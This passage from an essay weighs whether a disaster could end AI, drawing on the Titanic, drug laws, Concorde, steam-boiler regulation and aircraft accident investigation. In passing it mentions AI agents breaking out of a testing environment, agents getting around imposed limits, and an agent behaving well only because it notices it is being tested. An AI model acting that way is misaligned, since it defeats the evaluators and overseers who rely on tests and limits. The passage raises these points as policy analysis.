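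| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | several thousand infants | US drug amendments, 1962 | makers withdrew it; it returned in 1998 under strict controls |
| Concorde, 2000 | 113 | no new statute; regulators grounded the fleet until engineers had modified it | flew passengers again in 2001, retired in 2003 |

The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard. British law required even fewer, because its table of lifeboat requirements stopped at ships of 10,000 tons and the *Titanic* measured about 46,000. Adding lifeboats was an obvious and cheap remedy, and the owners soon put more on its sister ship, the *Olympic*, which sailed until 1935. In January 1914 delegates in London signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required a place in a boat or raft for everyone aboard, a continuous radio watch on the larger liners and an ice patrol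 in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept the convention from coming fully into force, but several governments adopted its rules on their own.

Passengers kept travelling by sea before the convention was agreed. Immigration to the United States, most of it by sea, rose from about 838,000 in the year ending June 1912 to nearly 1.2 million the next year.

This remedy may have contributed to another disaster. In July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland*, long known to be top-heavy, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The owners had added lifeboats and rafts three weeks earlier, and the historian George Hilton later argued that the extra weight made the ship capsize.

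The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made Elixir Sulfanilamide by dissolving an early antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and no federal law required it to. When patients began to die, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none. A stronger drug bill had been stalled in Congress since 1933, and Congress passed one within a year of the deaths.

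The 1938 law then protected Americans from most of the harm of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company, Grünenthal, began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs or organs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company applying to sell the drug for better evidence of safety, and the company never received permission. It had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and at least 17 affected children were born in the country.

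The 1962 amendments required drug makers to prove that a new drug works, and researchers to get patients' consent in trials. They also ended a rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill, largely about prices, before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. As a result, the law Congress passed in response to a safety failure was mostly about effectiveness. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients. Other economists have disputed this finding ever since.

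Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had flown passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident when one crashed outside Paris in July 2000. A strip of metal on the runway had cut a tyre, and a piece of the tyre struck the wing and burst a fuel tank. Engineers lined the tanks with Kevlar, Michelin designed a tougher tyre, and passenger flights resumed in November 2001. Air France and British Airways still retired the aircraft in 2003 because they had too few passengers, maintenance was getting more expensive, and Airbus no longer wanted to support a fleet of about a dozen. The crash hurt Concorde badly, but the fault that caused the crash was no longer the problem when the airlines retired the aircraft.

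The number of deaths in a disaster doesn't predict whether people will give up the technology. People gave up passenger airships and Concorde after the *Hindenburg* and Concorde disasters killed 149 people in total, but they kept using ocean liners after the sinking of the *Titanic* killed about ten times as many. Five cases, all famous for how they ended, are too few to establish a rule, but they show what kept some technologies in use.

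### What separates abandonment from reform

A disaster is more likely to end a technology when its users have a substitute. A traveller who no longer trusted airships could take a liner or, from 1939, a flying boat. Concorde's passengers could take an ordinary jet and arrive a few hours later. But in 1912 an emigrant from Naples could reach New York only by ship, and in 1937 a patient with a streptococcal infection had no better drug than sulfanilamide. Most of what AI does today could still be done by the people or older software that did it before, though more slowly or at greater expense. That will become harder as employers lose the staff who know how to do the work. However, the nearest substitute for an AI model that customers no longer trust is a rival company's model, and a customer who switches to that is still using AI.

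The number of people who rely on a technology matters for a similar reason. The *Hindenburg* carried fewer than 3,000 passengers in 1936. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. That figure overstates dependence, because many of them could stop without much trouble. Businesses that have built AI into their operations depend on it more. Curi also argues that so much of the world economy now relies on the construction of AI infrastructure that slowing it could do serious damage.

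An outage similar to Wooldridge's airline scenario has already happened without AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The airlines kept using Windows and security software because they could not have operated without them.

A known remedy makes reform easier, as lifeboats did, but it doesn't guarantee that a technology will survive. Engineers had a remedy for both the *Hindenburg* and Concorde. AI has no remedy as simple as adding lifeboats. According to Hertford College's report of a lecture by Wooldridge, he attributes chatbots' failures to their method, which is to match patterns in vast amounts of data instead of computing a reliable answer. Engineers cannot replace that method as they would a tyre.

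The drug laws are helpful here because they made companies produce evidence before selling a drug, so Congress did not need to know how to make one safe. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, Hinton wants a similar regulator for AI, with developers required to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before they release it. This approach is harder to apply to AI because a drug is a fixed molecule with a stated purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test. Approval before sale would also come too late for one scenario in Curi's report, in which a swarm of AI agents breaks out of a company's internal testing environment.

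The answer also depends on how broadly we define "a technology", because a disaster can end a single product more easily than a whole category of products. Concorde was a single type of aircraft, and aviation went on without it. Thalidomide was one drug among thousands. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, a competitor, kept expanding, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

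AI is many products, so a lethal software update to a self-driving car would give translators and radiologists little reason to stop using AI. But many of these products run on a handful of models, and a fault in one model could appear at once in every product built on it. The public may also not distinguish between AI products, just as voters turned against reactors of quite different designs after Chernobyl.

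A single disaster could well end a company or a type of AI product, but it seems unlikely to end AI. New laws are a more plausible result. The drug cases suggest that their content would depend on which bills were ready at the time, and Kefauver's experience suggests that the bill that passes may not fit the accident. Curi writes that AI executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the policies that leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe. American proposals already include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory "kill switch".

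### Harm without a spectacle

One reply to Wooldridge is that the disaster he is waiting for has already happened. *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that the *Hindenburg* ended confidence in airships because people died on camera, while AI's victims are scattered. Its examples are an insurer's algorithm that denies claims, driver-assistance software involved in fatal crashes, police reports with invented evidence, and chatbots that encourage suicide. Each case goes to court or is settled privately on its own, and no single image connects them.

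The post gives no count of these harms, and some of its examples are allegations that the companies dispute. The harms are also hard to count. Futurism cites an OpenAI estimate that more than half a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show possible signs of psychosis. We can't tell from this estimate how many of them were already ill, how many the chatbot made worse and how many it helped.

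Thalidomide is a partial answer to the objection. Its victims were also scattered, over dozens of countries and four years, and most families knew of only one affected child. Doctors still traced the damage to the drug in 1961, and the American law followed within a year. They were able to because the limb malformations were otherwise extremely rare, so a few cases in one clinic were enough to raise suspicion. Suicides, car crashes and refused insurance claims, however, are common and have many causes. The painkiller Vioxx is a closer parallel, since it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are also common. Millions of people had taken it before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a controlled trial showed the extra risk. If AI's harms are mostly of this sort, people may go on using it for years whether or not it deserves their confidence, and systematic comparison of users with non-users,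 rather than film of a disaster, would reveal the damage.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Abandoning hydrogen airships ended the danger because there were so few of them. The German government could break up the last *Graf Zeppelin*, and nobody could build another in secret. Even the drugs could be recalled. FDA inspectors followed Massengill's shipping records from wholesalers to pharmacies to patients and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made.

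A trained AI model is a file, and developers have published many capable ones for anyone to download. Nobody has a list of who holds the copies. Curi names this as one of the main obstacles Congress would face if it tried to shut AI down, and adds that experts doubt a kill switch could work on all AI systems. Her example is a hacker, allegedly from China, who used freely available Chinese models among other tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. A collapse of public confidence in AI would not have stopped the hacker from using those models.

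The rules that follow a disaster also have to reach everyone who could repeat it. American law has guarded against diethylene glycol in medicines since 1938, yet in 2022 the World Health Organization linked cough syrups contaminated with it and a related chemical to the deaths of at least 66 children in the Gambia. Governments can control new frontier models more easily than copies of old ones, because training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. They might therefore be able to halt progress after a disaster, but the models already in circulation would remain. Hospitals and schools might lose confidence in these models and stop using them, but criminals would not, so society could lose much of the benefit of AI and still face a good part of the danger.

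## Steam boilers: safety through design codes and inspection

Boiler explosions killed far more people than airships did, yet hardly anyone gave up steam. Factories, railways and riverboats had no good substitute, so engineers and governments had to make boilers safer while people kept using them. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013), a safety consultant's history of pressure vessels, reports that explosions happened almost daily by the end of the nineteenth century and that American boilers had practically stopped exploding by about 1970. Meanwhile, engineers had raised steam pressures from at most 10 atmospheres to about 160 in modern power stations.

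Boilers are therefore much better evidence than airships for premise 2 (that accident rates fell) of the hopeful argument. Premise 3, about what caused the fall, is harder to check because iron, pumps, inspection and the law all improved over the same decades.

### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed metal vessel that holds water over a fire. On an American riverboat of about 1850, the water could reach 170°C, and only pressure kept it liquid. If the shell split, the pressure dropped and about a seventh of the water turned to steam at once, with enough force to throw the boiler through several floors of a building.

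Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, explains how to calculate the strength of a cylindrical shell:

bursting pressure = tensile strength × plate thickness ÷ radius

Tensile strength is the pull needed to tear the metal. Engineers set a boiler's highest allowed working pressure by dividing its bursting pressure by a number called the factor of safety.

The typical steamboat boiler on the Mississippi and Ohio was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). If the iron tore at 60,000 pounds per square inch, a seamless shell of that size would burst at 60,000 × 0.25 ÷ 21, or about 714 pounds per square inch. The rivet holes along a seam might reduce that by two-fifths, to about 430. A boiler working at 110 pounds per square inch would then have a factor of safety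 of about four.

Corrosion reduced this margin by thinning the plates, and poor iron or a crack between rivets could remove it. Low water was another danger, because iron with fire on one side and no water on the other overheats and weakens. Until about 1850, most riverboats drove the boiler's water pump from the paddle shaft, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning at landings to save time, and most explosions happened at or near a dock.

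The safety valve, a plug held down by a weighted lever, was supposed to release steam before the pressure became dangerous. Plumbing & Mechanical describes how operators who did not want to lose pressure added more weight to the lever.

### Watt and high-pressure steam

James Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. They got much of their power by condensing steam to create a partial vacuum, which required a large cylinder, a condenser and plenty of cold water. Steam at higher pressure could push the piston by itself, so the engine was cheaper to build and could be small enough for a locomotive or a shallow riverboat. Langlois and colleagues add that high-pressure engines suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful but money and skilled mechanics were scarce.

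Watt thought the risk of explosion from high-pressure steam engines unacceptable. He and his partner Matthew Boulton refused to build them and warned the public against them, according to *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay by the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Soon after Boulton and Watt's patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States brought such engines into use.

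One of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam engines exploded at Greenwich in September 1803. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who explains that the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were doing their utmost to exaggerate the accident. They sold a competing engine, but they were also right that high-pressure steam was dangerous.

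Scholars disagree about whether Watt delayed high-pressure steam. Leveson, following the historians Cameron and Millard, thinks Watt's campaign against it and some well-publicised accidents slowed its adoption in England. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine say his patent held back better engines until 1800. The economists George Selgin and John Turner reply that the patent did little to block high-pressure engines and may have encouraged them, because inventors could avoid the patent by building engines without a condenser.

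Watt is not an encouraging example for people who see him as a precedent for slowing AI until safety research catches up. Trevithick had a locomotive running at about 50 pounds per square inch by 1804, so any delay after the patent expired was short, and engineers did not use that time to learn why boilers burst.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat killed several of the crew of the *Washington* on the Ohio River in June 1816. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions had killed 2,562 people by 1848. The historian Louis Hunter later estimated the deaths at about 3,270.

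In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, one of them locked, but the state legislature ignored it. A British parliamentary committee called for boiler inspections the same year, also without success. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* points out that these laws covered only travel within each state.

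Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat one steamboat bill. He said he had travelled widely without an accident and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order. Like the German airship record, his safety record was real but too short to prove much.

John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the main history of the subject, describes how this resistance gave way. In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed as many as 60 people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He learned from a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, was already studying boilers. The Institute had planned to rely on questionnaires because it couldn't afford experiments. Ingham agreed to provide about $1,500, which historians consider the first federal grant for scientific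 research.

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy and a great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, directed the work. One group built a small glass boiler, so that they could see the water, and an iron one three feet long. They also blew up boilers in a quarry. They refuted three popular theories:

- Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke up into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The experimenters found that it did not.
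- A respected steam engineer held that water entering an overheated boiler turned instantly into steam at explosive pressure. The experimenters injected water into hot, dry steam, and the pressure fell. The more water they added, the more it fell.
- Rivermen thought that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. The experimenters raised the pressure gradually, and the boiler burst anyway.

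The tests also exposed faults in existing safety devices. French law required steamboats to carry alloy plugs that would melt and give warning if the boiler got too hot. The Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a tube that let in heat but kept out pressure. Another group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure how iron and copper lose strength as they get hot. Its measurements gave designers some of the numbers they needed to use the bursting formula.

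The Institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837, with detailed proposals for a law. Few boatmen read them, as only 500 copies were printed apart from the version in the Institute's journal. The reports reached more readers in 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of its own study, which included long extracts from them. The old theories still persisted, and an 1872 article in *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of historical articles, was still refuting the idea that "explosive electricity" was to blame.

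### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

On 25 April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after leaving a landing near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, while Invention & Technology's figures for passengers and survivors imply more than 180. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill in January, but the House had been refusing to act. After the explosion, it agreed to legislate.

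The resulting law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner. Many inspections were hasty and some were fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could not tell how much pressure a boiler would hold just by looking at it. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This provision had little effect, because few victims sued and many owners had no money to pay damages.

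Congress replaced this system for passenger boats in August 1852, thirty-six years after the *Washington* exploded and following another series of disasters. The government now paid the inspectors. Once a year they had to test each boiler by pumping water into it until it reached one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with their quality, and every boat needed an adequate water supply to the boiler and a safety valve in a locked case. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and a passenger boat could not get its papers until it complied with the law. Western boat owners supported much of this, partly because it relieved them of the inspection fees. They also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

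The Evans safety guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the Act, was unpopular with the people who had to use it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the dispute.

### Deaths before and after 1852

Langlois and colleagues estimated deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers for every person-mile, meaning one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Grouping their yearly figures by the law in force gives these totals:

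| Period | Federal law | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | none until July 1838 | 735 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–52 | Act of 1838 | 1,557 | 111 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 578 | 72 | 28 |

Between the first two periods the death rate fell by more than 60 percent, but deaths per year rose because traffic grew so quickly. After 1852 both figures fell.

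Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the first Act in their statistical model, although the table seems to show that it worked too. The rate was already falling as mechanics improved boilers by trial and error. Langlois and colleagues therefore object to Burke's history, which describes an unregulated system that was failing until the government stepped in.

They did find a large effect from the 1852 Act. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more than four times as many explosions per person-mile in 1853 as there actually were, and about 1.7 times as many in 1860. This is fairly strong evidence for testing and inspection, but some of the improvement may have come from better water gauges and a steam pump that kept working while the boat was stopped, both of which came into wide use around 1850. When they moved the supposed date of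 the change to 1854 or 1856, they still found a drop, though a weaker one. Nobody recorded passenger mileage at the time, so the estimates rely on later reconstructions. The figures also leave out fires and collisions with sunken trees, and one bad explosion can distort a year's death toll, which was 10 in 1853 and 137 in 1859.

The worst explosion came after the period in the table. In April 1865 the *Sultana* stopped at Vicksburg, where workmen riveted a thin patch over a bulging section of boiler. The boat was licensed for 376 passengers but then took on more than 2,000 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. The captain, who owned part of the boat, was earning $5 for each enlisted man. Three days later the boiler exploded north of Memphis, killing more than 1,500 people, over two and a half times as many as all the western explosions from 1853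 to 1860 combined. The 1852 Act applied to the *Sultana*, but a yearly test could not catch a bad repair made days before the explosion.

### Insurers and the engineers' code

The federal steamboat law did not cover factory boilers, and for decades private organizations did much of the boiler inspection on land. Engineers and mill owners in Manchester founded an association in 1855 to inspect its members' boilers. In 1866, a year after the *Sultana* disaster, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company became the first American company to combine inspection with insurance. It insured a boiler only after inspecting it, and the owner had to accept further inspections to stay insured. Unlike inspectors under the 1838 Act, who received their $5 even if they overlooked a crack, an insurer might have to pay for the resulting explosion.

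Owners could decline private inspection. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) quotes a witness who described a boiler that burst in a bobbin factory beside a school, burying 25 children and killing eight, and who could not understand why factory boilers were left without any inspection. Britain later introduced official inquiries into explosions, starting in 1882, and required regular examinations of factory boilers from 1901. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson. The United States had about twice as many people and probably more boilers, but those differences do not explain why it had about 27 times as many deaths.

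Fifty-eight of those American deaths happened on 20 March 1905 at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. An old boiler, in use while a newer one was under maintenance, shot up through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed and burned. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December. Investigators blamed a hidden defect, probably a crack in a lap seam, where one plate overlaps the next. According to Farm Collector, such cracks grow slowly and ordinary inspection can miss them, so the modern code bars boilers with lap seams from high-pressure service after 20 years.

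Another shoe factory boiler exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, and the state adopted strict boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911 to write a code that any state could use, and published it in 1915. Much of the code covered basics, such as defining "maximum allowable working pressure", setting a minimum distance between rows of rivets and specifying how much steam a relief valve had to be able to release. It also required a factor of safety of five for new boilers. Most American states and Canadian provinces later made the code law.

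The code was only one reason for the fall in explosions that followed. Thomson also mentions better steel, reliable welding, a better understanding of how metal cracks, and methods such as X-ray and ultrasonic testing that reveal hidden flaws. Many factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors. But engineers applied much of the new knowledge through the code. As they became more certain about materials and stresses, they reduced the required factor of safety to four and then, in 1999, to 3.5.

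### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote for engineers who were beginning to let computers control aircraft, reactors and medical machines. She argues mainly that people used high-pressure steam before they understood it. Engineers learned quickly about heat and the strength of engine parts but knew little about what happened inside the boiler. Computers had likewise become powerful much faster than programmers had learned to write dependable software.

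She also warns against designing safety devices without knowing what causes accidents. Safety valves and melting plugs failed to stop the increase in explosions, partly because their designers did not understand boilers and partly because they assumed that owners and operators would be careful. Her software example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses whichever answer most versions give. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where identical parts tend to wear out at different times. But experiments, including some of Leveson's own, cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently, because separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

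The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, removed the usual hardware safeguards against an overdose because they trusted the software. The machine massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that designers of aircraft, weapons and medical devices still often replaced hardware safeguards with software.

The steamboat figures complicate her main point. Deaths per person-mile fell substantially before most boatmen could have read the Franklin Institute's findings, so mechanics were making boilers safer without a good theory. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since the findings did not stop the explosions of the 1840s, when inspectors still had no test to apply and owners had little to fear from the courts. Trial and error worked partly because there were hundreds of explosions to learn from and each harmed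 only a small part of the country. Leveson acknowledges that some computer-controlled systems are different, because even a few accidents in them may be disastrous.

### What a code for AI would measure

An inspector in 1853 could measure the thickness of a boiler plate, read the stamp on it and pump the boiler up to 165 pounds per square inch. If the boiler held, he had good reason to expect it to hold at 110 the next day, because higher pressure strains every part of the shell more.

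Nobody has found a similar quantity for a frontier model. Developers can measure the computing power used in training, and Anthropic used it in its first safety policy, published in 2023, to set something like a factor of safety. The company aimed to design tests that would give warning before a model had dangerous abilities, by a margin equivalent to about a sixfold increase in training computing power. But no formula connects computing power to danger as the boiler formula connects pressure to bursting. A better training method can make a model more capable with the same computing power. New software tools can also make a model more capable after it has been tested, much as the patch at Vicksburg changed the *Sultana*'s boiler between inspections.

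The best current approach is to test for dangerous abilities directly. Leading developers decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and test new models for them. If a model comes too close to having one, they add safeguards and pay experts to try to break them. This is more informative than measuring a model's size, but a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and someone else may get it to do more. A model can also resist a sophisticated attack but fail against a simple rewording that nobody tried.

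Developers can also count failures. By the rule used earlier for airship flights, a million test conversations without a dangerous answer would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, a billion conversations could include 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation assumes that real conversations resemble the test ones, but attackers look for ones that don't.

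For some uses, engineers can put the safety margin outside the model. Leveson praises a Canadian nuclear plant whose shutdown software, at only about 6,000 lines of code, was simple enough to check thoroughly and was backed by hardware devices to deal with some software errors. A company could similarly cap how much money an AI agent can spend, or keep it disconnected from a factory's controls. An inspector can check such limits without understanding the model. However, the limits protect people only as long as the agent cannot get around them, and each one makes the agent less useful.

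Some parts of the 1852 system do not depend on a formula. A government could pay AI inspectors itself, let them stop a release and license the people who run dangerous systems. But without an agreed test for what counts as a pass, the inspectors would be in much the same position as those of 1838, who could look at a boiler but had no way to tell whether it would hold.

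## Aviation: safety through learning from accidents

By 1853 inspectors could test a boiler before it went into service, but the first builders of flying machines had no such test, and a mistake in the air often killed the pilot. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 flights in gliders that he steered by swinging his body. In August 1896 his glider stalled, and he fell about 50 feet and broke his neck. His death prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, to start working on flight.

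### How the Wright brothers learned

In *Developing a technology with safety in mind* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford presents the Wright brothers as a model for developing technologies that may fail catastrophically. The brothers decided early that the main problem was control. Wilbur reasoned that if a pilot could control the machine under all conditions, an engine failure would mean a slow descent instead of a fall, so they spent years on gliders before adding an engine. They sometimes flew the gliders as kites from the ground, and when they rode them, they stayed low over the soft sand of Kitty Hawk, North Carolina.

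Each stage of the Wright brothers' work taught them things they would otherwise have had to learn from riskier flights. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables, so they built a small wind tunnel and measured the forces on up to 200 model wings. They used those measurements to design their 1902 glider, flew it hundreds of times and learned to turn it without falling into a spin. They already knew how to fly when they made their first powered flight in December 1903.

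Samuel Langley, who had more money and an earlier start, prioritized power. He launched his full-sized machine twice in late 1903 without first testing it as a glider, and both times it fell into the Potomac River, though his pilot survived.

The Wrights' method reduced the danger but did not remove it. In September 1908 a propeller blade split during a demonstration for the US Army. The aeroplane crashed, badly injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

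Crawford does not claim that AI developers can copy this pattern. He thinks experts in each field have to judge how careful to be, because safety takes time and money. He also thinks the brothers were lucky that the danger of flying was obvious. Early X-ray technicians, unaware of any hazard, calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many eventually needed amputations.

The wind tunnel is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. It was useful because the forces on a small wing predict the forces on a large one fairly well. AI developers can try ideas on small models first, but large models sometimes have abilities that small ones lack. An AI agent might also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with wings.

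### From wreckage to a compulsory repair

The Wrights learned mostly before anyone died. Airlines, which fly far too often to avoid every accident, also needed a way to learn from crashes. The modern procedure has four main steps:

1. Investigators gather evidence. They map the wreckage and sometimes reassemble it, and they recover two recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, height and the position of the controls, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit.
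2. An agency that does not regulate airlines leads the investigation. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1975. It can therefore criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which belongs to that department and approves aircraft designs.
3. The investigators publish their findings on the cause, with recommendations. International rules make prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of the inquiry.
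4. The regulator decides whether to make a remedy compulsory. The FAA does so through an airworthiness directive, which applies to every American aircraft of the type. An owner who misses the deadline may not fly.

Near misses can teach the same lessons as accidents without the deaths. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

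The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what they wrote. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Because people choose what to report, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

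According to *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019), the most important change came after two airliners collided over New York in 1960, in circumstances like those of a collision four years earlier. The authorities published an analysis of the causes and made the preventive measures compulsory. By 1989, an incident in which two aircraft passed two miles apart could lead to an analysis as thorough as that of the 1960 collision. Fiebig contrasts this with computer security, where companies repeatedly suffer from faults that already have a fix. The credit agency Equifax lost the data of more than 143 million people in 2017 because it had not installed an available update.

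Even in aviation, many investigations never reach the third step. IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met governments' obligations. The figure was 78 percent for North America and 19 percent for Africa. Africa also has the highest accident rate, though poverty may explain both.

### The Comet

Britain had already shown how much an investigation could achieve. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. To keep passengers comfortable, the pressure in the cabin had to be 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than usual.

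On 10 January 1954 a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), BOAC then suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, considered possible causes ranging from engine fires to cracks in the wings, and engineers modified the aircraft to deal with them.

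The committee had no reason to suspect the cabin's structure. De Havilland had pressurised a test section 18,000 times before it cracked, and the company expected a Comet to make only about 10,000 flights. The Board's chairman assured the minister that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March, although nobody knew why the first one had crashed. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, also while climbing out of Rome, killing 21 people.

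The minister then withdrew the Comet's certificate, and the government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin for metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. His engineers built a tank around a Comet that had made 1,230 flights, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight while jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that this simulated a three-hour flight in five minutes.

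The engineers used water instead of air for safety. A cabin pressurized with air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it burst, destroying the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split with much less force and they could see where the split began.

After 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin tore open from the corner of an escape-hatch window. It had lasted 3,060 flights in total, while the Comets lost near Elba and Naples had made 1,290 and 900. The difference was not surprising, because the fatigue lives of supposedly identical structures can vary by a factor of nine or more.

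The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but the investigators needed the wreckage to show that it had destroyed this one. The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with television cameras, which nobody had used for such a purpose before, and had recovered about 70 percent of the aircraft by the end of August. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while the wings were still attached, so the cabin had failed first. The Farnborough engineers worked out that other pieces might lie further back along the route, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a section of the cabin roof. The section contained two small windows for a radio aerial, and the metal beside one of them showed signs of fatigue.

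De Havilland's own test had misled the company because its engineers had first pumped the test section up to twice the working pressure to prove its strength. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there in later tests and made the section last much longer than the cabins in service. The engineers had also estimated that the stress near the corners averaged 28,000 pounds per square inch. Farnborough's measurements suggested about 43,000 at the edge of the window, roughly two-thirds of what the metal could bear.

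The court found that de Havilland had followed good practice for its time and did not blame it, but regulators then changed the practice. According to FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules from July 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* adds that de Havilland published what it had learned, so competitors benefited too. They probably gained more than de Havilland did. Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* reports that the improved Comet 4 took four years to arrive, and that the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 came to dominate the market.

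### Deaths per passenger boarding

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures airline safety by dividing passenger deaths by passenger boardings. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) explains that he prefers this to deaths per mile or per flight because it gives the fraction of passengers who die. MIT News' *Study*, an article on his work with Jan Reig Torra, gives the worldwide figures in the first two columns below. The third column applies each rate to 4 billion boardings, about a year's traffic just before the Covid-19 pandemic.

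| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths in 4 billion boardings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
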